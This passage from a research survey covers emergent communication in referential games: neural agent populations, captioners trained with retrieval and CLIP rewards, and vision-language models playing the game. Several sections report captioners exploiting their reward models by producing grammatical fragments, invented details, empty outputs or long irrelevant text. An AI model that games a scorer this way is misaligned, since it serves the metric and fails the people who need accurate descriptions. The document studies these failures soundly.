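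The scores also depend on how the new listener trains. When Vital and colleagues repeated the identity task, their listeners identified only 1% of the people, even with a re-run of the original agents. This is possibly because they used 128 messages per training step, compared with 4,096 in the original experiment, so their listeners saw far fewer examples. For ImageNet, new listeners named the right class 14% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The messages therefore contain some information about the class, although Vital and colleagues conclude that they contain none in particular. Still, 14% is low for messages that let the original listener pick the target from 1,024 candidates 99% of the time.

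### Populations of speakers and listeners

Experiments with people have found that larger groups develop more systematic languages. To test whether this also holds for neural networks, Chaabouni and colleagues trained 1, 10 or 50 speakers with an equal number of listeners, pairing them at random at every step. Each agent trained about as often as it would have in a single pair. The tests used 1,024 candidate images. The noise columns show how much success fell when random noise was added separately to each agent's image features.

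| Agents | CelebA: success | CelebA: loss from noise | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 37.9% | 96.1% | 18.9% |
| 1 pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 35.8% | 97.6% | 27.8% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 37.6% | 95.8% | 14.6% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 38.9% | 95.3% | 15.2% |
| 50 pairs with imitation | 92.8% | 32.7% | 96.7% | 12.9% |
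| 50 pairs with imitation and voting | 93.1% | 32.4% | 96.9% | 12.8% |

Increasing the population size alone did not consistently help. Populations were more robust to noise than single pairs on ImageNet but not on CelebA, and 50 pairs did no better than 10. Training 50 pairs on ImageNet also took about 45 times as much computing time as training one, so a researcher could instead train many single pairs and keep the best.

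Imitation and voting both helped. In the imitation steps, speakers in a random group learned to send the same messages as the group's most successful speaker. In voting, which had also helped in the caption game, all the listeners read the same message and the program averaged their probabilities. Chaabouni and colleagues did almost as well on CelebA with much less computation by training a single pair and regularly replacing its listener with an untrained one. Success was 92.2%, and the loss from noise was only 18.3%. However, new listeners learned the resulting code no faster.

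Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, offer a likely reason why size mattered so little. If some agents only speak and others only listen, the speakers never need to agree on a code, because the listeners can learn each speaker's private one.

Toquebiau and colleagues compared populations of separate speakers and listeners with populations whose agents took both roles and, as listeners, also learned to imitate the speaker. The speaker saw all the candidate images and sent one of 100 symbols. With ten COCO photographs and ten agents, the separate speakers and listeners succeeded 83% of the time, but two speakers chose the same symbol for the same scene only 10% of the time. Agents with both roles and imitation training succeeded 97% of the time and agreed 82% of the time. Without the imitation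 training, they succeeded 98% of the time and agreed 67% of the time, so taking both roles accounted for most of the difference.

The lower success of the separate agents doesn't explain their disagreement. When Toquebiau and colleagues trained both kinds of population to 95% success on CelebA, agreement was 74% among agents with both roles and 16% among separate speakers. The separate agents needed 20 million rounds to reach that success rate, while the agents with both roles needed 500,000.

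In a game with two photographs, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents that each played both roles agreed between 91% and 92% of the time, so the number of agents again made little difference. Agreement made a code easier to learn. In a game with patches of colour, a newcomer needed about 10,000 rounds to understand a population trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 for one trained with strong imitation.

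Population size had a much larger effect when agents drew instead of sending symbols. In Kim (2026), *Drawing with Strangers*, 16 populations trained separately, and speakers from one then played with listeners from another. The speaker drew a few straight lines, and the listener chose from ten candidates. With handwritten digits, success between agents from different populations rose from 23% for single agents that had practised with themselves to 90% for populations of 256. With CIFAR-10 photographs, it rose from 16% to 46% for populations of 64. Members of the same population of 64 succeeded with each other 60% of the time.

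These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Chaabouni and colleagues tested agents within their own population, and agents from separate populations can't be expected to share arbitrary symbols, however many partners each has had. A drawing can resemble its subject, which gives separate populations something in common. In larger populations, the sketches came closer to reference drawings that a program had made to resemble the pictures. The sketches still looked highly abstract to people, so success between agents from separate populations isn't evidence that a person would understand them.

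### Two altered views of one photograph

Kim's speaker and listener saw different pictures of the same kind of object, which requires images labeled by kind. Dessì and colleagues got a similar effect without labels by altering each photograph separately for the two agents. Their speaker sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 2,048.

They took the alterations from SimCLR, a method for training vision networks without labels. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each photograph and trains a network to give them similar vectors, while giving other photographs different ones. The listener's task is almost the same, except that one of the two vectors must first pass through a symbol:

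$$L=-\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(m,\,x'_{\text{target}})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{128}\exp\left(\cos(m,\,x'_k)/\tau\right)}$$

Here m is the listener's vector for the symbol, x′ₖ is its vector for its own version of candidate k, and τ is a temperature of 0.1.

Without alterations to the images, SimCLR's task would be trivial, because one network always gives two identical pictures the same vector. The game with unaltered images isn't quite that easy, but the agents can win it by comparing brightness or colour. If the images are altered so that the speaker sees a dog's head in warm colours and the listener sees its back, blurred and tinted blue, the symbol helps only when it stands for something both agents can detect. That could be the kind of animal or the grass around it, and one common symbol seemed to mean living things in the grass.

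To measure how closely the symbols matched ImageNet's classes, Dessì and colleagues used normalised mutual information:

$$\text{nMI}=\frac{I(S;C)}{\tfrac12\left(H(S)+H(C)\right)}$$

I(S;C) is the number of bits that the symbol S gives about the class C, and H is the number of bits needed to specify either one. A second measure gives partial credit for related classes. For pairs of pictures with the same symbol, it averages how close their classes are in the WordNet dictionary's tree of categories, so a cat and a dog count for more than a cat and a skyscraper.

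| Source of the symbols | nMI | WordNet similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained on identical pictures | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Agents trained on altered pictures | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| SimCLR features sorted into 2,048 clusters | 0.59 | 0.18 |

Chance alone would give an nMI far above zero here, so 0.58 does not mean that the symbols and classes match more than halfway. There were about 50,000 test photographs, or 24 per symbol. If the speaker used all its symbols equally often but assigned them at random, each would cover at most about 24 of the 1,000 classes, and the nMI would be about 0.51. Uneven use of the symbols lowers that level somewhat. Dessì and colleagues confirmed that the association was stronger than chance for both pairs of agents in the table, but the WordNet score, which more than doubled, is clearer evidence that the alterations helped.

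They also tested the speaker's vision network on four photo datasets by training a simple classifier on its features. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for VOC07, where the score is average precision.

| Vision network | ImageNet | Places205 | iNaturalist2018 | VOC07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker trained on altered pictures | 59.0 | 47.9 | 30.8 | 77.0 |
| SimCLR | 60.6 | 49.0 | 31.8 | 78.7 |
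| Network trained with human labels | 76.5 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 87.5 |

The speaker learned visual features almost as good as SimCLR's. Communication probably wasn't the reason, since SimCLR sends no symbols and did slightly better. The altered pictures are a more likely cause, because both methods use them and the agents trained without them learned very poor features. The game did produce a better code than SimCLR. When Dessì and colleagues turned SimCLR's vectors directly into symbols, SimCLR picked the target 57% of the time, compared with 82% for the agents.

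### Do harder games make codes more human?

The effect of making the game harder depends on how it is done. Altering the pictures lowered success but brought the symbols closer to human categories. Adding more randomly chosen candidates improved success on new pictures and made the messages more useful to new listeners, but did not change topographic similarity.

Training with random candidates, at least in smaller games, doesn't prepare agents for similar ones. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, agents trained with 31 random distractors and four-word messages. They then succeeded 86% of the time with 99 random ImageNet distractors, but only 31% of the time when all 99 came from the target's class. As a remedy, the paper proposes letting the speaker see the candidates, test its message on an internal listener and adjust the wording before sending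 it. This raised success most when the candidates were similar.

Vital and colleagues trained agents on messages in which each word had a 50% chance of being blanked out. The agents responded by repeating information, as human languages do. With 4,096 candidates and half the words missing, they succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 6% for agents trained on complete messages. With complete messages, both kinds of agent succeeded 97% of the time. Training with missing words didn't help when the pictures were noisy.

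Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, test the claim most directly. They expected harder games to produce codes that are easier to translate into English. Their agents described COCO photographs with six symbols from a set of 64, and the listener chose from ten candidates. They then trained a translation model on the messages and on English captions, without pairing the two. BLEU compares the model's translations with the closest of five human captions, and the CLIP score measures how well a text fits the picture.

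| Distractors | Success | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| From different categories | 78% | 9.2 | 0.191 |
| From the same broad group, such as animals | 77% | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| From the same category, such as giraffes | 71% | 7.4 | 0.180 |

The hardest game didn't produce the most translatable code. When every candidate image shows a giraffe, the word "giraffe" can't distinguish them, and Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on features such as camera angle, background and object size instead. These agents also used the smallest share of the available symbols.

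Even the best translations were far from human captions. Translated messages from untrained agents had a CLIP score of 0.15 and human captions scored 0.29, and the best code closed less than a third of that gap. The differences in CLIP score between games were smaller than the variation in those scores, but the difference in BLEU between the best and worst games was much larger than the variation in BLEU.

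None of these experiments tested whether people could use the messages to find the target. Dessì and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their symbols are clear enough for people to work with. Translating the messages doesn't settle the question, because the translator can add details that the messages don't contain. One of Levy and colleagues' translations ended with "and a mouse", although the picture showed no mouse. The translation model was trained on captions of similar length and apparently added words to reach that length, so a person reading the sentence couldn't tell which words came from the agents.

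## Captioning models trained by playing the game

A captioning model trained only on human captions tends to produce generic ones, and may describe two different streets full of cyclists with the same sentence. Researchers have therefore added the referential game as a second stage of training. A pretrained captioner is the speaker, an image-retrieval model is the listener, and the speaker earns more reward the more strongly its caption points the listener to the target. This stage needs photographs but no new captions.

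Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Show, Tell and Discriminate*, trained a captioner in this way with REINFORCE, using the other photographs in each training batch as distractors. Later experiments mostly took their listener ready-made from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into comparable vectors. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with accompanying text. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, define the reward for a caption c of target t as

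$$R(c,t)=\log\frac{\exp\left(s(c,t)\right)}{\sum_{k}\exp\left(s(c,k)\right)}$$

where s is the dot product of the caption's vector and a picture's vector, and the sum runs over all candidates. The fraction is the listener's probability for the target. The reward is −4.6 if that probability is 1% and −0.7 if it is 50%, so a caption can earn partial credit even when the listener picks the wrong picture.

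In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used the similarity between the caption and the target image as a simpler reward, with no distractors. They then measured how often CLIP ranked the right COCO photograph first.

| Captions | BLEU | Right photograph ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner trained on human captions | 32.5 | 21.8% |
| After training for CLIP similarity | 6.2 | 42.5% |
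| After training for CLIP similarity and grammar | 16.9 | 35.8% |
| Human captions | – | 29.5% |

Captions from the model trained for similarity alone worked better with CLIP than human captions did, but they often broke down into fragments. One caption about planes outside a foggy terminal window ended with "motion position area motionn". CLIP was trained to match texts with pictures, which doesn't require detecting bad grammar. Cho and colleagues therefore trained CLIP's text network to recognise captions with repeated, missing or shuffled words, and added a grammar score from it to the reward. This made the captions readable again but removed about a third of the improvement in retrieval.

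### Captions that only the network understands

Even a grammatical caption can work on a retrieval model and be useless to people. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) tested this with sets of ten frames from the same video scene. People had written captions for the target with all ten frames in view. ClipCap, a small captioner that connects CLIP's vision network to the language model GPT-2, was given only the target. A CLIP listener found the target 27.9% of the time with ClipCap's captions and 17.4% of the time with the human ones, where chance was 10%.

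The researchers then gave people the captions for all 522 sets in which the CLIP listener had succeeded with ClipCap's caption and for an equal number in which it had failed.

| Listener | Human captions | ClipCap's captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

CLIP's 50% results from how the researchers chose the sets, so 27.9% is the fairer figure. People's 12.8% is more striking, because they did barely better than chance even though the selection favoured captions that had worked for CLIP.

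ClipCap and the listener had never played the game together, so they can't have learned a private code through reward. ClipCap's captions were short, vague and often wrong (one described a kitchen with "a bunch of televisions on it"), but they usually changed from one frame to the next. One possible explanation for the listener's success is that both systems relied on CLIP to process images. A slight difference between frames may have changed ClipCap's mistakes in a way that matched how the listener represented the images. Dessì and colleagues could not explain how the listener picked the right frame from such captions, and they tested only one captioner with one listener.

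### Discriminative finetuning

In the 2023 experiment, several of the same researchers then trained ClipCap on the retrieval reward. They kept the CLIP listener fixed and presented each target with 99 random distractors. They used REINFORCE to update GPT-2 and the small network that passes it the visual features.

The clearest results come from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images captioned with the alt text that website authors gave them. In the test with people, the nine distractors were among the images most similar to the target, excluding near duplicates.

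| Captions | BLEU | CLIP, 100 random candidates | People, 10 similar candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap | 7.3 | 82.5% | 36.2% |
| ClipCap after the game | 3.9 | 94.4% | 47.6% |
| Alt texts | – | 81.6% | 42.8% |

People found the target 11 percentage points more often after the captioner was trained on the game. With 500 pictures per kind of caption, that gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The trained captioner's five-point lead over the alt texts is less certain if each caption had only one reader. The alt texts were also a weak benchmark. One was "digital art selected for the #", which the original ClipCap reproduced exactly. The trained version mentioned a boy in a pond and a lot of stars. Across the test set, the adjectives most typical of ClipCap included "biological" and "trendy", and those most typical of the trained version included "red", "green" and "denim".

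BLEU fell by almost half even though the captions became more useful to people, because the reference captions were poor descriptions. With COCO's more descriptive captions, BLEU barely moved, from 32.6 to 32.3, and success with CLIP rose from 74.2% to 84.8%. The training also made ClipCap's captions less like those in its first dataset. For the version first trained on alt texts, BLEU on COCO rose from 8.5 to 14.0 without the model seeing a COCO caption.

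A listener can pick the right image even when the caption is partly false. The trained captioner wrongly described one cartoon avatar as a bird but also mentioned the avatar's pink nose, which was enough for people to find it.

Dessì and colleagues also tried harder training games, in which up to ten of the 99 distractors resembled the target. With ten similar distractors, success on COCO rose slightly, to 85.2%, but success on Conceptual Captions fell from 83.6% to 82.0% and BLEU on COCO fell to 29.2. They suspect that the captioner had begun to exploit quirks of this particular listener. Their captioners also set a record on the video frames, with up to 36.2% success. But CLIP was again the listener, and the earlier experiment had shown that captions that help CLIP tell such frames apart may be almost useless to people.

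### Longer training and a richer start

Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi (2024), in *No Detail Left Behind*, continued the same training for 100 passes through the data instead of 20. Success with the fixed listener kept rising, by 7.9%, while CIDEr fell by 15.4%. CIDEr, like BLEU, compares a caption with human ones, but gives more weight to phrases that are rare in other captions. Part of the fall could be harmless, since a more specific caption overlaps less with a generic human one. But the captions also contained more invented details.

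Reward can encourage such inventions because guessing a colour raises the average reward if the guess leads the listener to the target more often than away from it. When Gaur and colleagues also trained its vision network, the captioner became more likely to attach a colour to the wrong object, such as calling a train red when the forklift was red. CLIP is poor at detecting this kind of mistake because its scores depend more on which words a caption contains than on how they fit together.

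They reduced the problem by giving the captioner better examples before the game. A language model merged the five human captions of each photograph and added details from a machine-written description. It was instructed to follow the human captions wherever the two disagreed. The game then used groups of similar pictures, and the groups grew larger during training.

| First training on | Game | CIDEr | Success, 3 similar candidates |
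|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO captions | Random distractors, language network learns | 108.2 | 53.3% |
| Ordinary COCO captions | Similar pictures, both networks learn | 84.2 | 67.2% |
| Enriched captions | Random distractors, language network learns | 27.8 | 59.1% |
| Enriched captions | Similar pictures, both networks learn | 29.7 | 65.2% |

CIDEr scores are comparable only between rows with the same first training, because the references differ. When the captioner was first trained on ordinary captions, the harder game moved its captions away from the references. When it was first trained on enriched captions, the harder game raised its success rate without this effect, presumably because the captioner had already learned to mention details and was less likely to invent them. CLIP was the listener in both training and testing, so the success rates don't establish how well people would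 do with the same captions.

### LoGIC: 1,250 candidates and a listener that learns

*Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (Dutta and Dukkipati, 2025) uses a much larger game and also trains the listener. Its method, LoGIC, uses 1,250 candidates. One speaker is Qwen-VL, a pretrained vision-language model, and another is a much smaller captioner built from a vision network and GPT-2. The listener reads each caption with Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. A small added network turns Phi-2's output into a vector, which the listener compares with the candidates' vectors.

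A training step works as follows:

1. The speaker sees the target and writes five captions of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. For each caption, the listener gives every candidate a probability. The reward R is the probability of the target.
3. The program makes captions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
4. The listener learns by minimising −log R, so it adapts to the speaker's captions.

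The third step uses GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of policy-gradient training in which the captions for one picture serve as each other's baseline. In its standard form, caption j receives the weight

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_5)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_5)}$$

If the five rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, their mean is 0.3 and the weights are about −1.1, −0.6, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.7. The fourth caption becomes more likely even if it lost the round, because its reward is above the mean.

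LoGIC also reduces the reward by 5% for each step back from the end of the caption, so the first of 32 tokens gets only about a fifth of it. The reasoning is that a caption can still go wrong after a good first word. (The published formula subtracts the sum of all the token rewards instead of a group average. This would make every word less likely, so it is probably a misprint.)

On COCO, the training raised Qwen-VL's BLEU-4, the usual version of BLEU, from 27.8 to 29.0, and its CIDEr from 82.2 to 83.0. The BLEU scores in the abstract don't match the results table. The abstract reports a rise from 44 to 46 for Qwen-VL and a score of 31 for the small captioner, whose BLEU-4 in the table is 16.3. The abstract's figures may be averages of the table's four BLEU scores, which count sequences of up to one, two, three and four words. The geometric mean of those scores is 31.5 for the small captioner.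 For Qwen-VL it is 44.7 before training and 46.6 after, but only if its two-word scores, which look implausibly high beside the others, are each ten points too large. Either way, BLEU improved by between one and two points, and the table doesn't show how much results varied across the three training runs.

### What more overlap with human captions shows

A higher BLEU score shows that Qwen-VL's captions became slightly more like COCO's, but not that they became more informative. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, the captioner described cyclists on a busy street "with a blue sign", a detail that none of the five human captions mentioned. The sign could help a listener choose between two streets full of cyclists, but mentioning it lowers BLEU. LoGIC rewarded informativeness, and measuring that would require a listener that hadn't trained with the speaker, preferably a person.

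BLEU is more useful for detecting a collapse of the language. Dutta and Dukkipati trained the small captioner again with fewer candidates or a weaker listener. They don't specify which version of BLEU they used for these scores.

| Candidates | Listener's language model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Phi-2 | 31.2 |
| 400 | Phi-2 | 23.9 |
| 150 | Phi-2 | 15.0 |
| 50 | Phi-2 | 9.1 |
| 15 | Phi-2 | 3.4 |
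| 1,250 | GPT-2 medium | 0.6 |

In the smaller games, the captioner learned to name only colours, which is a good strategy with few candidates. If ten colours were equally common, naming the right one would win 53% of rounds with 15 candidates but only 0.8% with 1,250. In earlier experiments, adding more randomly chosen candidates made invented codes more precise but no more like a human language. Here the captioner already had English words for the details, so the need for precision favoured fuller descriptions.

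The weaker listener, with 355 million parameters, ranked the target among its ten most probable candidates 80% of the time, compared with 0.8% for guessing, even though its partner wrote gibberish. The listener's language model had learned English before the game, so pretraining alone doesn't stop a jointly trained listener from learning a private code.

Two features of the small captioner should have limited its drift. First, it was initially trained on the 8,000 captioned photographs of Flickr8k, which connected words with pictures, so the method is not quite as unsupervised as its description suggests. Second, the pretrained weights of its vision network and GPT-2 then stayed frozen. Only the layers that pass visual information to GPT-2 and the final layer that gives each word its probability were trained. Frozen weights preserve what GPT-2 learned about which words follow each other and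 make some changes harder to learn, but the trainable final layer can still change which words come out.

The captioners in the table apparently all had these protections, yet their BLEU scores still ranged from 0.6 to 31.2. Freezing weights and starting from captions evidently help only if the game and the listener also favour ordinary English. For Qwen-VL, the researchers used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This restricts how the model can change, whereas the KL penalty in the cartoon experiment directly limited how much the captions could change.

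### Using similar pictures to correct a caption

Picking the exact target isn't the only way to use retrieval as a reward. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Identity Mapping*, use the caption as a search query in a collection of captioned pictures. They take the five pictures whose texts are closest to the caption and compute

$$R=\left\|\frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5}v_r\right\|+\sum_{r=1}^{5}\frac{\cos(v,v_r)}{2^{\,r-1}}$$

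where v is the vector of the original picture and vᵣ is that of the r-th result, scaled to length 1. The first term is high when the five results resemble each other, which is more likely if the caption is detailed. The second is high when they resemble the original. A detailed description of the wrong thing can do well on the first term, so only the second penalises errors. And because the captioner gets credit for finding similar pictures, it loses little by giving two nearly identical photographs the same caption.

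*Re³Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also uses retrieval to improve the captions before calculating the reward. The captioner first drafts a caption for each training picture. The program then searches for pictures that look similar and for texts similar to the draft, and compares the sentences that recur in each set of results. Sentences that recur in both sets suggest what the draft should keep. Those that recur only for the similar pictures point to omissions, and those that recur only for the similar texts point to errors. The captioner uses this comparison to rewrite the draft, and the reward function scores the new version. Training teaches the model to produce such captions from the picture alone, so it needs no searches afterwards.

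The table shows how well captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B conveyed relations between objects, as measured by a question-answering test on 500 COCO pictures. The second reward, from *SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), compares the objects, attributes and relations in a corrected caption with those in a reference.

| Reward | GRPO alone | GRPO with Re³Cap |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 23.8% | 30.3% |
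| Match with reference details | 31.2% | 41.1% |
| Similar pictures retrieved | 44.2% | 46.0% |

The untrained model scored 23.8%, and ordinary supervised learning on detailed captions raised that to 39.6%. For this model, the choice of reward mattered more than the rewriting. Training for CLIP similarity without the rewriting brought no improvement. Jia and colleagues attribute this to CLIP being poor at capturing how the parts of a description fit together, which leaves its score open to exploitation.

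Re³Cap needs no new annotation, but its searches rely on a collection of about a million captioned pictures and produce little useful advice when the collection is small. The advice also favours what similar pictures have in common. If most pictures of kitchens show a window, the advice may include one even if the target kitchen has none. A detail unique to the target is unlikely to appear in the advice, although a listener often needs that detail to rule out hard distractors.

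### Answering questions from the caption

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the choice between pictures with multiple-choice questions about a single picture. A text-only language model answers them from the caption, and the captioner's reward is the share of correct answers. The captioner doesn't see the questions, so its caption has to include any detail they might cover, such as the colour of a frisbee.

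A large vision-language model wrote the questions. A smaller one tried to answer each question with and without the picture, and the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly with the picture but not without it. This removed questions that a model could answer from general knowledge or from hints in the wording. The program also shuffled the answer options each time, because language models tend to prefer certain positions. About 75,000 pictures remained, and the researchers used GRPO to train a captioner with three billion parameters.

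For comparison, Xing and colleagues trained the same captioner with two vision-language models, used separately, that rated each caption against the picture. UnifiedReward gave higher ratings to short captions, and the captions became shorter until the captioner wrote only ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave higher ratings to long captions, and the captioner learned to produce long passages unrelated to the picture.

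| Captioner | Average accuracy of answers from its captions |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 39.9% |
| Trained with UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4% |
| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5% |
| Trained with CapRL | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 48.3% |

These failures resemble those of CLIP rewards and of LoGIC's weaker listener. As with the overconfident listener in the coloured-shapes game, training leads the captioner to write unusual texts that the scoring model rates too highly. Multiple-choice questions are harder to exploit in this way because each answer is either right or wrong, and a long irrelevant passage doesn't help answer a question about the colour of the frisbee.

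However, the evaluation in the table is very close to the training reward. In both, a version of the language model Qwen2.5-3B answers questions from the caption, so the captioner may partly have learned to write for that model. In a more independent test, the researchers trained other vision-language models on either the new captions or earlier captions of the same pictures. The new captions raised average performance on 12 benchmarks from 56.7% to 58.7% with one set of pictures and from 57.1% to 59.9% with another.

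CapRL's reward doesn't penalize length, and an accurate extra sentence might contain the answer to a question. The best strategy is therefore to describe everything, including details that nobody would need to find the picture.

### Longer captions are not always more specific

*When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) separated the two properties by comparing four descriptions of each of 5,000 COCO photographs. One was an original human caption. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other three: a wordier version of that caption with no new information, a composite of all five human captions, and a description based on the photograph itself. For example, one original caption mentioned three girls playing a video game. The wordy version added phrases such as "in the current situation", and the composite added that the girls were sitting together and using Nintendo Wii controllers with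 wheels.

To measure specificity, the researchers used CLIP to score each description against all 5,000 photographs and recorded the rank of the correct photograph. A rank of 1 means CLIP scored the description higher with its own photograph than with any other.

| Description | Average rank of the right photograph |
|---|---|
| Written from the photograph | 7.9 |
| Composite | 12.2 |
| Original human caption | 26.8 |
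| Wordy version | 34.2 |

The composites remained more specific than the wordy versions after the researchers controlled for length. Thirty people also preferred the composites to wordy versions of equal length, although they only chose the description they liked better and didn't have to find a picture with it. Longer captions tended to be more specific among the original human captions, but not among GPT-4o-mini's descriptions.

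How a prompt limits length also matters. When Kapur and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and slightly more specific. With a limit of 200 characters, the average rank was about ten places worse than for concise descriptions of similar length. The model may drop the least useful details when asked to be concise, but stop early when given a fixed limit.

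The measure still depends on CLIP, which had probably seen many of the original COCO captions in training. CLIP also reads at most 77 tokens, so it can't score the long captions that a reward like CapRL's encourages. To test whether false details could improve a description's rank, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini change one detail in each of 37 accurate composites. The average rank worsened from 17 to 31, so a false detail usually made a description less specific by this measure. But these changes weren't chosen to raise the score. A captioner trained on a CLIP reward can generate many false details, and training reinforces the few that raise the reward, which may be how Gaur and colleagues' captioner learned to invent them.

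## Pretrained vision-language models as players

Vision-language models such as GPT-4o can play a referential game without being trained for it. The prompt contains the rules and the candidate images, and the model writes a description or picks an image. Both players have already learned English, so they use words like "dog" the same way from the first round and don't have to develop a shared code. The speaker's remaining task is to choose the few words that distinguish the target from that round's distractors for that particular listener.

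### One word or a hundred

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had four models play both roles. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are for older models than those in use now. Both players saw all ten candidates, in different orders. Each score is an average over 300 rounds, each with new pictures, and has a standard error of at most 2.9 points.

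The pictures were flags (some real, some designed by a language model), COCO photographs, and computer-generated CLEVR scenes of simple solids such as cubes and cylinders. The table shows success when the prompt limited the message to 1, 5 or 100 words.

| Model | Flags | COCO | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78%, 94%, 97% | 91%, 92%, 100% | 50%, 88%, 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67%, 84%, 87% | 79%, 83%, 85% | 54%, 74%, 84% |
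| Qwen2-VL-72B | 70%, 73%, 72% | 82%, 88%, 83% | 51%, 62%, 63% |
| Pixtral-12B | 9%, 11%, 4% | 14%, 12%, 17% | 11%, 11%, 14% |

Ten different photographs usually show different things, so the word "giraffe" is enough to identify the target if no other photograph shows a giraffe. CLEVR scenes all contain the same few kinds of solid and differ in how these are combined. No single English word describes a combination such as a small red cube next to a metal cylinder. When limited to one word, GPT-4o won half the CLEVR rounds. A speaker and listener could do as well if they sorted all scenes into six equal groups and the speaker named the target's group, even without seeing the distractors. With up to 100 words, the speaker can list the objects, and GPT-4o's success rate rose to 95%.

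The word limit explained only some of the failures. Qwen's success on CLEVR rose from 51% with one word to 62% with five, but only to 63% with a limit of 100. Even with 100 words available, it must have misdescribed scenes or failed to match descriptions to them. Pixtral's success was close to the chance level of 10% everywhere, but it picked the right flag 40% of the time from GPT-4o's five-word descriptions, so it was probably worse at speaking than at listening. When Pixtral had to describe flags in natural language, its messages included "zibu kuku yaya bibi".

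### Invented words

Under the one-word limit, some models invented words although they were supposed to use natural language. GPT-4o did so in 46% of its messages about flags, 14% of those about COCO photographs and 64% of those about CLEVR scenes, but almost never when it could use two words. Qwen invented none.

Carmeli and colleagues counted a word as new if it was in neither the WordNet dictionary nor the vocabulary of a standard language-processing program. Their count therefore includes both compounds of English words and wholly invented words. "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", which GPT-4o used for photographs, each join two English words to get around the limit, and a person can still understand them. "Zylo", which it used for a CLEVR scene, gives an English reader no clue to its meaning. GPT-4o invented the most words for the pictures that English words described least well, and its success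 was also lowest on those pictures.

In another condition, the researchers asked GPT-4o to invent a compact vocabulary. The speaker looked at the candidates, made up words with definitions, and used them to describe the target. With messages of about ten characters, success on flags was 89%, compared with 79% for natural language. The invented vocabulary also helped with COCO photographs, but not consistently with CLEVR. GPT-4o's vocabularies had 10.6 entries on average for ten pictures, so it mostly gave each picture a name, which works less well for scenes with many objects. Occasionally it defined one word using others. For example, a "snarp" was a "zorp" (a matte cylinder) close to a "plok" (a small cube).

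The character count overstates the gain in efficiency. In several examples from Carmeli and colleagues, the speaker gives the listener its whole vocabulary. "Rondak" is defined as "A red background with a black-outlined circle", and the listener reads ten such definitions before it gets a one-word message. If the definitions don't count towards the length, the speaker could just as well number the pictures and send "7". An invented vocabulary saves effort only if the players use it for many rounds, and here the pictures changed every time.

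A listener without the definitions can also misread a word that looks like English. One speaker used "Redcross" for the Swiss flag, which has a white cross on red. A model that hadn't seen the definition looked for a red cross and chose another flag. Listeners that didn't know about the special vocabulary lost 10 to 15 points on flags and 30 to 40 on CLEVR. When prompted to do so, some models could also produce codes that outsiders found hard to read.

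### Too many words, and still ambiguous

Without a strict limit, pretrained models tend to write too much. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, compared eight models with people on 1,485 photographs. Each target was one object in a photograph, and the other objects in it were the distractors. People wrote three descriptions of each target and spoke two more. The default prompt asked the models for a description that identified the object, and the brief prompt also asked them to be as concise as possible. Human listeners then saw the unmarked photograph and either clicked on the object they thought was described, or answered that they couldn't find it or that several objects fitted.

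| Description | Success | Only one object of its kind | Several of the same kind | Words that didn't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default prompt | 59.8% | 83.3% | 48.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, brief prompt | 51.7% | 80.7% | 37.4% | 52.8% |
| People, written | 89.3% | 91.3% | 88.3% | 7.3% |
| People, spoken | 92.2% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 9.2% |

The last column covers only descriptions that identified the target. GPT-4o was the best of the eight models, yet about nine tenths of its words in these descriptions did not help identify the target. Listeners also found that 24% of its default descriptions fitted several objects. The brief prompt raised this to 32%, so GPT-4o must have cut useful words along with useless ones.

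A description can be both too long and too vague if the speaker describes the object as though nothing else were in the picture. For a photograph of a parade, one person wrote "The fire truck farthest from the camera," while one of the models explained what a fire truck's emergency lights are for. Several model descriptions also began by mentioning the red box that marked the target for the speaker, even though the listener couldn't see the box.

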